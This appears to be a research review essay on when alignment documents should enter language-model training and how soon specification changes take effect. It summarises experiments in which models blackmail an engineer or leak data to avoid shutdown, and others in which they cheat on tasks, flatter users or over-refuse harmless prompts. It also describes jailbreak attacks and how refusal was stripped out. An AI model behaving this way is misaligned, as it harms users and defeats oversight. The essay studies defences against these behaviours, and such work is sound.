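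Uneven gaps between runs make the average wait longer, because a revision is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one. If a gap of 24 months is followed by one of 5.5, a revision that arrives at a random time waits an average of 10.3 months for the next run to start, compared with 7.4 months if the two gaps were equal. It then waits L months more. Anyone planning to teach rules through pretraining would need a schedule that is both fast and dependable, and OpenAI's schedule before 2026 was neither.

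### Two faults found late

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o. In the release notes, it promised better problem-solving and a model that was more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Four days later OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too readily. In June it also withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week. That update was supposed to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

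Neither withdrawal needed any training, because OpenAI could restore the previous version. This is the quickest repair, but it works only if the previous version didn't have the same fault. If a fault comes from the base model, every version built on that base may share it, and the developer has to train the fault away or start again from an older base. The release notes don't identify the stage of training that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The speed of the repair is evidence that recent changes are easy to undo, which a developer might well see as a reason for making changes late in training.

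OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters relayed on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the preceding model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" in *GPT-6 Astra*, and credited work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

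By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Seven weeks is less than the three to four months gw estimates for a large run, so OpenAI probably did not start pretraining that model in response to the failed tests. It may already have had another run under way, or it may have kept the same base model and changed the later training. OpenAI has not disclosed which stage caused the problem, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra.

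A developer that finds a serious fault can start a new pretraining run at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled one, which removes the T/2 wait. But the run would still take L months, and post-training and a new round of tests would follow. Models don't stay in use for very long now. 新智元's *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT for less than six months, from its launch in April 2026 to its withdrawal on 14 October. A new pretraining run of 3.5 months would take more than half that time. The premise about late faults therefore seems sound, at least for faults that appear only after all of a model's training.

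### If base models change faster

An interval of five or six months is already much shorter than two years, so the premise that base models are seldom replaced looks weaker, and it may weaken further. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Smaller companies are also finding large savings. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of around $500,000.

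More frequent runs shorten the wait only up to a point, because a revision still can't take effect until the run finishes. If a developer starts each run as soon as the last one ends, T equals L and the average wait is 1.5 × L. With 3.5-month runs, the average wait is 5.3 months, still longer than the average interval between revisions of the Model Spec. Overlapping runs could reduce the wait further, but never below L. Back-to-back runs would have to take about five weeks each to match the 1.9-month wait estimated for post-training.

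However, developers may not want shorter runs. Greater efficiency lets them train the same model in less time or a better model in the same time, and competition favours the better model. After matching DeepSeek's model with so little compute, Magic went on to use ten times as much. OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss might change that preference. A company that had reached the limit could still pretrain again at the same loss, with different documents about how its models should behave.

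If new base models came every three months and each run took six weeks, a revision would take three months on average to reach a finished base model. OpenAI already writes the Model Spec about that far ahead, so it could put a current version into pretraining without changing how it plans.

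## Adding alignment data late in pretraining instead of from the start

Instead of waiting for a new base model, a developer could reload a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining, add documents about the behaviour it wants, and repeat only the last part of pretraining and the post-training. In the runs by Tice and colleagues, that would make a change ten to a hundred times cheaper, but this is useful only if documents added late work about as well as those added early. Three experiments have compared earlier and later starts, and their results seem at first to disagree.

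### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model learns how to behave as an AI from the text about AI in its pretraining data. They pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same web text and varied only the material about AI systems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test questions, based on books, essays and podcasts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The misaligned action always brings something useful for many goals, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

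For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents per question, in the form of research papers, news reports, lectures or science fiction. In these documents, an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and the text explains why the AI avoided the alternative. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no documents written for them, so they test whether the effect carries over to new questions.

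Before post-training, a model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 45% of the article questions and 40% of the textbook questions. Including the documents throughout training lowered these rates to 9% and 6%. Removing most of the existing text about AI lowered them less, to 31% and 22%.

Tice and colleagues trained two more models to test the timing. One received the documents only during midtraining, the last 9% of its training text. The other received them only during a stage of continued pretraining after midtraining. The researchers call this stage the final 1% of training, although its 1 billion tokens are closer to 0.2% of the 551 billion total. All the models then had the same post-training. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action in the article questions. For the last column, the researchers first told the model that it was a helpful, honest and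 harmless AI assistant.

| When the documents appeared | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

In the base models, the documents had a larger effect when they were added later, and the extra stage almost eliminated misaligned choices. Post-training then made all three of these models worse, especially the two that had seen the documents late. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which deal with deception and the pursuit of power by AI systems, and the safety examples in their post-training data, which deal mostly with users who want help with something harmful. The model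 given the extra stage still finished only two points behind the model that saw documents throughout, with an eleventh of the synthetic text.

Tice and colleagues conclude that adding the documents only in midtraining captures most of the benefit. That holds for the base model, and for the finished model when it gets the extra instruction. Without the instruction, midtraining achieved only about half of the reduction achieved by using the documents throughout, while the extra stage achieved about nine tenths. The gap may be due to concentration, since the documents made up half of the text in the extra stage and only 1% in midtraining. It may also be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run.

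Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing most discussion of AI from the training text. After post-training, and without the extra instruction, the rates were 15.6% with documents throughout, 20.4% with documents in midtraining and 11.9% with the extra stage. Midtraining again did worst, but the order of the other two reversed. A two-point gap between single runs is therefore weak evidence that the early documents added anything.

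Adding the documents late reduced the average loss of capability from four points to two. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the late versions scored 47%, compared with 51% with the documents throughout and 53% with no documents.

Timing had a stranger effect when the added documents described AI systems behaving badly. In the base models, these documents raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% when they appeared throughout pretraining, and to 74% when they appeared only in the extra stage. After post-training, the rate was 35% for the model trained without the added documents, 46% for the model trained on them only in the extra stage, and 27% for the model trained on them throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

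### Rewritten web pages and a warning tag

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, had already found that including harmful web pages in pretraining can make a model comply with fewer harmful requests later. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and used a classifier to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). After pretraining, they trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then trained them on school mathematics problems. The problems were harmless, but this kind of further training tends to make models refuse less often. After the mathematics training, a model pretrained on all the pages complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for one pretrained only on pages that scored 0.

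Maini and colleagues concluded that a model needs to meet dangerous subjects in order to learn how to respond to them, so they rewrote the harmful pages instead of deleting them. They added each kind of rewriting in turn and measured compliance after the mathematics training:

- Pages with scores of 1 to 3 kept their facts but gained an explanation of the context. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Compliance fell to 33.6%.
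- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other refuses and gives a reason. Compliance fell to 25.1%.
- Some of the dialogues also became educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong. Compliance fell to 20.0%.

The last intervention was a warning tag, a special token that Maini and colleagues inserted at random points in harmful passages and never in safe ones. A model trained on this text learns to expect the tag when a passage is dangerous. This makes possible a decoding method called SafeBeam. (Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into an actual answer.) SafeBeam keeps several partial answers in play and extends each with likely next tokens. For every extended answer it then looks up

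p(warning tag | prompt and answer so far)

and discards the half with the highest values. From the rest it keeps the answers that the model considers most probable, and repeats the process for the next token. With the tag and SafeBeam, compliance fell to 8.4%.

These gains may have come with more refusals of harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no such increase, but when Minder and colleagues tested the released model, it refused a third of their harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own small models did.

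Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only during fine-tuning, after standard pretraining. That model complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% for the model that had seen the tag in pretraining. Introducing the tag in pretraining worked much better here, but the comparison doesn't show whether the tag has to be present from the start of pretraining.

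Sam, Goyal and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, studied that question in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They used the same interventions and model size as the earlier paper and pretrained each model on 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. Until then, each model trained only on safe pages.

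The best time to start the interventions depended on the decoding method. With ordinary decoding, which here meant sampling each token from the ten most likely, the safest base and instruction-tuned models were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% was best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining was best at all three stages.

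How the methods work may explain this. SafeBeam depends on accurate probabilities for the tag, and a model trained with the tag from the start has had more training in predicting it. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and found that safe and harmful text were easiest to tell apart in models trained with the tag from the start. Ordinary decoding doesn't use the tag's probability to filter answers, so it depends on what the model already tends to write. Sam and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that a model may need to learn basic language and facts before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

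Sam and colleagues found one exception to this pattern when they attacked the models with strings of characters optimised to make each one comply. Under this attack, SafeBeam worked better in models whose interventions started after 20% or 60% of pretraining than in those that had them from the start. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start also meant more safety data in total, but reply that more data did not consistently make the models safer. This is a good reply for ordinary decoding, where the model with the most safety data was not the safest. It is weaker for SafeBeam, where the model with the earliest start usually did best but had also seen the tag most often, so timing and quantity could each explain the result.

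The main limitation for the argument from iteration cost is that none of these starts was very late. A developer who reloads the checkpoint at 60% still has to train on 240 billion tokens, almost five times as many as in Tice and colleagues' midtraining. The experiment supports some delay, at least with ordinary decoding, but it doesn't show whether adding the data only in the last few percent of pretraining would be enough.

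### The same reflections, early or late

Minder and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of timing from that of quantity. They started from a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, harm and the use of power. They had another model comment briefly on parts of web pages, in the first person, as an assistant with those values might. They inserted these reflections, which averaged 53 tokens, at random points in the text, each after a special marker. About a tenth of the documents received a reflection. Half of the annotated text was text that Maini and colleagues' classifier labeled harmful, and the other half was a random sample of harmless text. The reflections made up about 0.55% of the 500 billion training tokens.

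Minder and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the reflections throughout pretraining. For the late version, they took an ordinary model from just before the last tenth of its training and trained it to predict only the reflections, with the annotated documents as context. Both versions therefore learned from the same reflections and the same ordinary text. A third model was trained on the reflections both throughout and at the end. All three then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, whose answers followed the same constitution.

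Adding reflections late in pretraining was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks. Minder and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of attacks, including persuasive rewordings, role-play and prompts that another model repeatedly refined. The late version resisted them at least as well as the early one, and both did better than the ordinary model. This may be because recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in post-training, as Minder and colleagues suspect. However, they could easily remove the resistance from any of the models by editing out the internal direction associated with refusal or by changing the format of the conversation.

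The early version did much better on questions about values. One test has 678 situations with four possible actions each, only one of which is consistent with the constitution. In one situation, the organiser of a composting scheme has to choose between giving residents the evidence and pressuring them in various ways. The early version chose correctly in 66.7% of cases and the ordinary model in 55.2%, while adding reflections late made little difference. On the hardest third of the questions, the early version was 14 points ahead of the late one.

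The gap was larger still on dilemmas that none of the training had targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them or take the risky action, which is to hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The early version chose the risky action 19 points less often than the late version and 18 points less often than the ordinary model, so the late reflections gave no benefit. The early version also ranked truthfulness and justice highest across the dilemmas, whereas the late version and the ordinary model favoured learning and creativity, which the constitution doesn't mention.

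The early version's one important weakness was corrigibility, meaning whether an AI accepts correction from people. On the dilemmas about corrigibility, the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices. Although the early version had better values in general, it was not more willing to be corrected, and that willingness is one of the things safety researchers most want from an AI.

The two versions were matched on tokens but differed in other ways. The late version learned the reflections in one block, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was falling to zero. This stage also took about 73,000 training steps, instead of the roughly 25,000 it replaced, because each step contained a lot of padding. A better-designed late stage might have had a larger effect. Minder and colleagues trained each version once, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions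 but not variation between training runs. The gap on the unfamiliar dilemmas was also far smaller in their 1.7-billion-parameter models.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in more than their timing, and the differences explain a good deal of the disagreement.

| | Tice and colleagues | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest start | About the last 0.2% of training | The last 40% | The last 10% |
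| Safety text, early and late versions | 5.5 billion and 0.5 billion tokens | More with an earlier start | The same reflections |
| Tests | AI choices like those in the documents | Harmful requests like those in the refusals | Harmful requests, the constitution, unfamiliar dilemmas |
| Safety examples in fine-tuning | Mostly about misuse | Refusals of harmful requests | Answers following the same constitution |

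The number of documents does not explain why adding them late worked for Tice and colleagues but failed on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas. Tice and colleagues gave the late versions of their model far fewer documents than the early one, which should have put them at a disadvantage, yet the version with an extra training stage nearly matched the early one. Minder and colleagues gave their early and late versions the same reflections and found a wide gap between them on the dilemmas.

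A more likely explanation is that the tests were close to the training text. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents for the article questions, so the models had in effect read thousands of worked examples of each question. The textbook questions had no documents, and the extra stage worked well on those too, with 12.6% misaligned choices after post-training compared with 9.6% for documents throughout. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on the same themes. A model that has read many accounts of an AI accepting shutdown does not have to generalise very far to choose shutdown in a new question. The reflections of Minder and colleagues were comments on ordinary web pages, so a model had to generalise further to decide what an AI should do about a fraudulent drug trial.

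Tice and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for this. They also tried midtraining on fiction, including 881 million tokens of public-domain stories rewritten to give the characters a kind and steadfast AI companion. The stories had much less effect than the targeted documents, despite containing more tokens. Tice and colleagues say the similarity between documents and test questions may be the main reason, and add that many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery. They tried the stories only in midtraining, so such indirect material might work better from the start, as the reflections did.

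*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* found that models of up to 110 billion parameters learned to follow several rules robustly only if midtraining or post-training included demonstrations.

The choice of post-training also affects which starting point looks best. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the documents reduced misaligned choices by 36 points in the base model, but by only 22 points after post-training. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the early version was only 3 points better than the ordinary model on the dilemmas when pretraining ended, but 18 points better after fine-tuning. The advantage probably grew because this fine-tuning connected the assistant with the voice of the reflections, while Tice and colleagues' post-training was about something else.

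The cheapest way to compare starting points is to test the base models and skip post-training. Someone who did that would have concluded from Tice and colleagues' models that adding the documents late was clearly better, and from Minder and colleagues' models that timing hardly mattered. Both conclusions would have been wrong for the finished assistants.

Stronger post-training might also reduce the need for the documents. Tice and colleagues ran their questions on Olmo 3 7B, a finished open model of similar size trained without their documents. It chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, the same as their model with the extra stage. Its predecessor, Olmo 2 7B, did so 7.7% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, which is lower than any model in the results table above. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the Olmo models differ in many other ways, including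 much more pretraining and a fuller post-training process. Still, 35% is a high starting point, and a developer with better post-training could see a smaller benefit from the documents at any stage.

### What late documents seem to cover

The evidence for adding alignment data late is strongest for behaviour that a developer can describe in advance and illustrate directly, such as refusing harmful requests or making choices in recognisable situations like a shutdown or the training of a successor. Developers are also likely to want several attempts at teaching these behaviours, because attackers find new jailbreaks and researchers think of new situations. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) proposes adding such data in a stage before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The base model writes structured reasoning about both safety-related and ordinary requests and then trains on it, so developers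 don't need a separate model to write the documents.

Accepting correction probably belongs in the same group. Minder and colleagues' early reflections did not make models more willing to accept it, while Tice and colleagues' documents, many of which deal with oversight and control, greatly reduced misaligned choices even when they were added last. The two tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it would be rash to assume that early training on general values produces corrigibility without documents that address it.

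The evidence favours an early start for teaching models judgement in situations that nobody has written about. That evidence comes mainly from one experiment with 3-billion-parameter models and one run per version, and nobody has yet repeated it with a late stage as concentrated as Tice and colleagues' extra billion tokens. Doing so would take fairly little compute, since it could start from an existing checkpoint.

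Until someone does it, a developer has to weigh two possible mistakes. If it leaves out the early documents and Minder and colleagues are right, no amount of midtraining will give the finished model the missing judgement, and the developer will have to wait for the next base model to fix the problem. If it includes them and they turn out to be unnecessary, it wastes a little compute and perhaps loses a few points on benchmarks. Either way, it can still use the last stretch of pretraining for the documents that need several attempts.

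## Midtraining on a specification, and what later training leaves of it

Tice and colleagues wrote their documents to match a set of test questions. A developer can instead write documents about its behavioural specification and add them in midtraining. If the specification changes, the developer writes new documents and repeats only midtraining and post-training. Several groups have found that such documents change a model's behaviour, but they disagree about how much of the change remains after post-training.

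### From a specification to training text

A developer needs many thousands of texts that agree with the specification but don't repeat one another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic produces them from its constitution:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. Claude divides each type into subtypes (one example is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI), which gives several thousand in all.
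3. With the constitution in its prompt, Claude drafts several documents of each subtype.
4. A fresh copy of Claude checks each draft against the constitution and rewrites it.

Some of the documents criticise the constitution, because Anthropic wants a realistic range of opinions. But when a document quotes Claude, the quote must follow the constitution. The most effective documents imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

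Sid Baines and colleagues followed a stricter plan in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They combined 36 situations with 68 types of document, such as incident reports and job descriptions, and assigned each document one part of a set of rules. Another model then rejected documents that misstated a rule or added new criteria. This check and a search for near-duplicates removed about a fifth of the documents. With a plan like this, revisions should take less work, since a developer who changes one rule can replace the documents about it and keep most of the others.

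Documents seem to teach these facts better than conversations do. Kutasov and colleagues converted each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chats. The researchers suspect that pretraining has accustomed models to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that assistants make things up.

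Developers usually mix the documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text so that the model doesn't lose other abilities. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) combined 300 million tokens of documents with 300 million tokens that the model had already been trained on. Post-training then follows as usual.

### Two reasons for the same preference

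Demonstrations often don't show why the assistant behaves as it does. A model trained on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie might learn to favour affordable things, American things, or only certain cheeses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents can supply the missing reason. They wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by American values. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model, each on documents about a different specification, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

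The two models generalised differently. The model trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, which the fine-tuning conversations never mentioned. The other model gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

It is less clear that the documents changed what the models learned from the conversations. They might simply have made one model thriftier and the other more patriotic. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models and calculated an interaction to separate the two explanations. Let T(d, c) be the strength of a value in a model, where d is 1 if the model had the documents and c is 1 if it had the cheese conversations. The interaction is

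T(1, 1) − T(0, 1) − T(1, 0) + T(0, 0)

The interaction between the documents and the conversations is zero if their effects are independent, and positive if the two together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve results, two for each model, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three of the models, the version trained on documents about American values was less pro-American with the cheese conversations than without them. Each result came from a single seed, compared with four in the original experiment, so some of the inconsistency may be due to chance.

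Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In their test, a model handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Their specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They first trained the models on documents about this specification, then fine-tuned them on short exchanges in which a user asks one question and the assistant answers in line with the specification.

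The comparison method left out the documents and used fine-tuning on similar exchanges that also spelled out the assistant's reasoning. Baines and colleagues later ran the same test on the models that Li and colleagues had released. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, Baines and colleagues |
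|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor alignment fine-tuning | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Reasoned demonstrations only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The large effect on Qwen2.5 is therefore well supported. On Qwen3, reasoned demonstrations alone achieved most of the reduction, and the documents added only three points in the second measurement.

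The documents came to 41 million tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them would take about seven H100-hours at the speed the chips reached in Tice and colleagues' runs. Training it on 300 million tokens of documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text would take about 100. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,250 and 80,000 example conversations, and found that training on the documents first reduced the number needed for a given result. Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many. Qwen3 needed about one-sixtieth as many if the conversations left out the assistant's reasoning, and one-tenth as many if they included it.

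This 40-fold reduction doesn't include the documents. If a conversation averages 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, 80,000 conversations contain 80 million tokens, while 2,000 conversations plus the documents contain 43 million, so the total amount of text falls by only about half. But a developer who wants to try several sets of conversations can reuse the midtrained checkpoint and write only 2,000 new conversations each time.

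After training on enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did almost no harm in the test, whether or not it had also trained on the documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may therefore add little when a developer does a lot of post-training on reasoning. They call for harder tests, because this one could no longer show a difference once both scores were near zero.

### Results at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

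Kutasov and colleagues used much more text. They trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, then trained every model on the same general chat data. In one test, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The best mixture of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution does not directly mention such situations. The rate was still falling when the documents and stories totaled 350 million tokens.

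Kutasov and colleagues then checked whether the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, using several versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class. The versions trained on the documents stayed ahead throughout. But the reinforcement learning environments were aimed at harmlessness, so they rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

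This particular fault could be remedied with much less text than the documents contained. The conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas eliminated harmful conduct in a closely related test with only 3 million tokens, about a hundredth as much. The argument for using the documents is that they might also improve behaviour that no conversation covers. Anthropic has found the whole set of methods useful enough to apply to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

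Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash. They started with a list of desirable traits, midtrained the model on generated documents about a world in which Gemini has those traits, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrate them. They tested the models in four settings unlike the training data. In one, the model acts as a therapist while a simulated patient tries to make it endorse delusions. In another, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make the model violate a given trait. Fine-tuning improved the results in all four settings. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. General abilities stayed roughly the same.

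The researchers had failed for many weeks before this, often because midtraining severely damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained checkpoint seemed to help. When they started from a model that could already converse and use tools, they could not always tell whether it was refusing to take a harmful action or had forgotten how to use the tool. They also found that early models could list the intended traits without reliably showing them in conversation, so a developer who only asked such a model about its values would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

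Writing good documents took several attempts too. Many early ones had the same plot, in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises it was right, and the researchers suspect that this taught the model something muddled. A short list of traits also worked worse than a fuller account that explained how to weigh traits against each other and when to set one aside. The researchers did not test these lessons separately, but their experience suggests that the labour of finding a recipe can cost more than the training. A developer with a working recipe should find later revisions easier, but would still need to check each new set of documents for patterns like the repeated plot.

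### Midtraining on reasoned answers

Zhengyue Zhao and colleagues used a different kind of text in *Safety Mid-Training*. They took 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary, and had each base model write notes on the request, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences. The model then wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model filtered the results. The training set contained about 200 million tokens. On Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer fell from 25–34% to 5–8%. Scores on general tasks also rose.

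Most of the improvement remained after later training with no safety data. After fine-tuning on general tasks only, the 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of attacks, compared with 13.6% for the same model without midtraining and 14.5% for one midtrained on Tice and colleagues' documents. Zhao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and general prompts with training on general prompts alone. Leaving out the safety prompts made the 4-billion-parameter model without midtraining 13.2 points less safe, but the midtrained one only 1.4 points.

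However, these results offer little support for training on documents about a specification. When Zhao and colleagues left out the notes and kept only the reasoning and answers, the models were about as safe. So the improvement came mainly from worked examples of how to answer requests, which resemble fine-tuning data. A developer who changed a rule would have to generate new answers to the prompts it affects.

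The training stage at which Zhao and colleagues used these examples still mattered. When they used the same reasoning and answers for ordinary fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of attacks, no better than after standard fine-tuning. The rate was 7.5% when they used the examples for midtraining.

### Reasoning training without safety data

Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the effect of alignment documents would survive something close to a commercial training process. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number of tokens about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. They mixed no ordinary text in with the documents. All three versions then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement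 learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions finished in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than they had found. In chats, including conversations from real ChatGPT traffic that tend to produce deception, both versions with documents did at least as well as the one without. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour rarely mattered. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training on any text about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model. When the models acted as agents that could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible programming tasks, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

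Reinforcement learning improved the results of every chat test except one about blackmail, and on tests other than Tice and colleagues' questions it had a larger effect than the documents. The documents might therefore have seemed useful in tests run before reinforcement learning, yet have made little difference to the finished models.

Korbak and colleagues regard these results as preliminary. They tried only one kind of document, and concede that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but this also meant that the model saw no later examples of how to act on what it had read. A commercial developer would normally include such examples.

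### What 164 examples can undo

Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later examples contradict the documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks choose crews for trading voyages, so that models could not already know its rules. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which gives priority, for instance, to crews with fewer voyages that year. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 choices in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheaper one, and tested them on choices in which it was more expensive.

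They also replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with choices that clearly favoured one motive. The table shows how often two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in the conflicts. One was midtrained on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text.

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text |
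|---|---|---|
| All 8,192 fit both motives | 90% | 37% |
| 164 favour the lower price | 13% | 5% |
| 164 favour the charter | 92% | 77% |

The documents had a large effect when the examples were ambiguous, but the 164 contrary examples removed nearly all of it. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens raised the figure only from 13% to 17%.

The result is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 8,028 examples contained no information about which motive should prevail. Every example that did contain such information contradicted the documents. The last column shows that 164 examples raised charter-following from 37% to 77% in the model without charter documents, three quarters of the improvement achieved by 190 million tokens of midtraining. For a rule that a developer can demonstrate, a few well-chosen conversations may be almost as good as a large collection of documents,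 and they are far easier to revise.

Documents gave more protection when fewer conversations contradicted them. Baines and colleagues retrained Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model with the lesson reversed in 2% of its training conversations. The rate of harmful actions in the email test rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model trained on the same conversations without the documents. With 20% reversed, the model trained with documents reached 67%, the same rate as a model with no alignment training.

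Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that the later examples never demonstrate, which is perhaps the main reason to use documents. Seven of the charter's rules could decide a choice, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Midtraining on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly even without the documents.

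Much of the benefit seems to have come from worked examples inside the documents. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with ambiguous fine-tuning, documents with worked examples raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised it to 37%. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that reasoned answers did more than notes.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues midtrained models on the rules of an invented programming language, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations of half the rules. The models' use of the other rules declined during fine-tuning, from 75% to 50% in the largest model. The demonstrations omitted these rules but did not contradict them, and any practical set of demonstrations omits some part of a long specification.

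Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence further. A Gemma model with 26 billion parameters practised choosing crews in ambiguous cases, with a reward for each correct answer. When it answered without reasoning first, it ended up only 8 points more likely to follow the charter than a model that had never read about it, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. When it did reason, its advantage shrank slightly over 256 training steps. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

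GLM-4.5-Air showed a similar gap between words and behaviour. After the 164 contrary examples, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. As with the early Gemini models, a developer would have had to test the model's choices to find the problem.

### Grafting the change onto a finished model

Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason for their reinforcement learning, but repeating a commercial post-training process after midtraining would have been impractical. They used a shortcut called grafting. They trained the base model on the documents, calculated how much each parameter had changed, and added those changes to the finished version of the same model:

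θ(new) = θ(finished) + [θ(documents) − θ(base)]

Each θ is the full list of a model's parameters. The finished model must descend from the same base model, so that each parameter has a counterpart. Addition works only if the changes from the documents and from post-training do not interfere much, which is more likely when both sets of changes are small.

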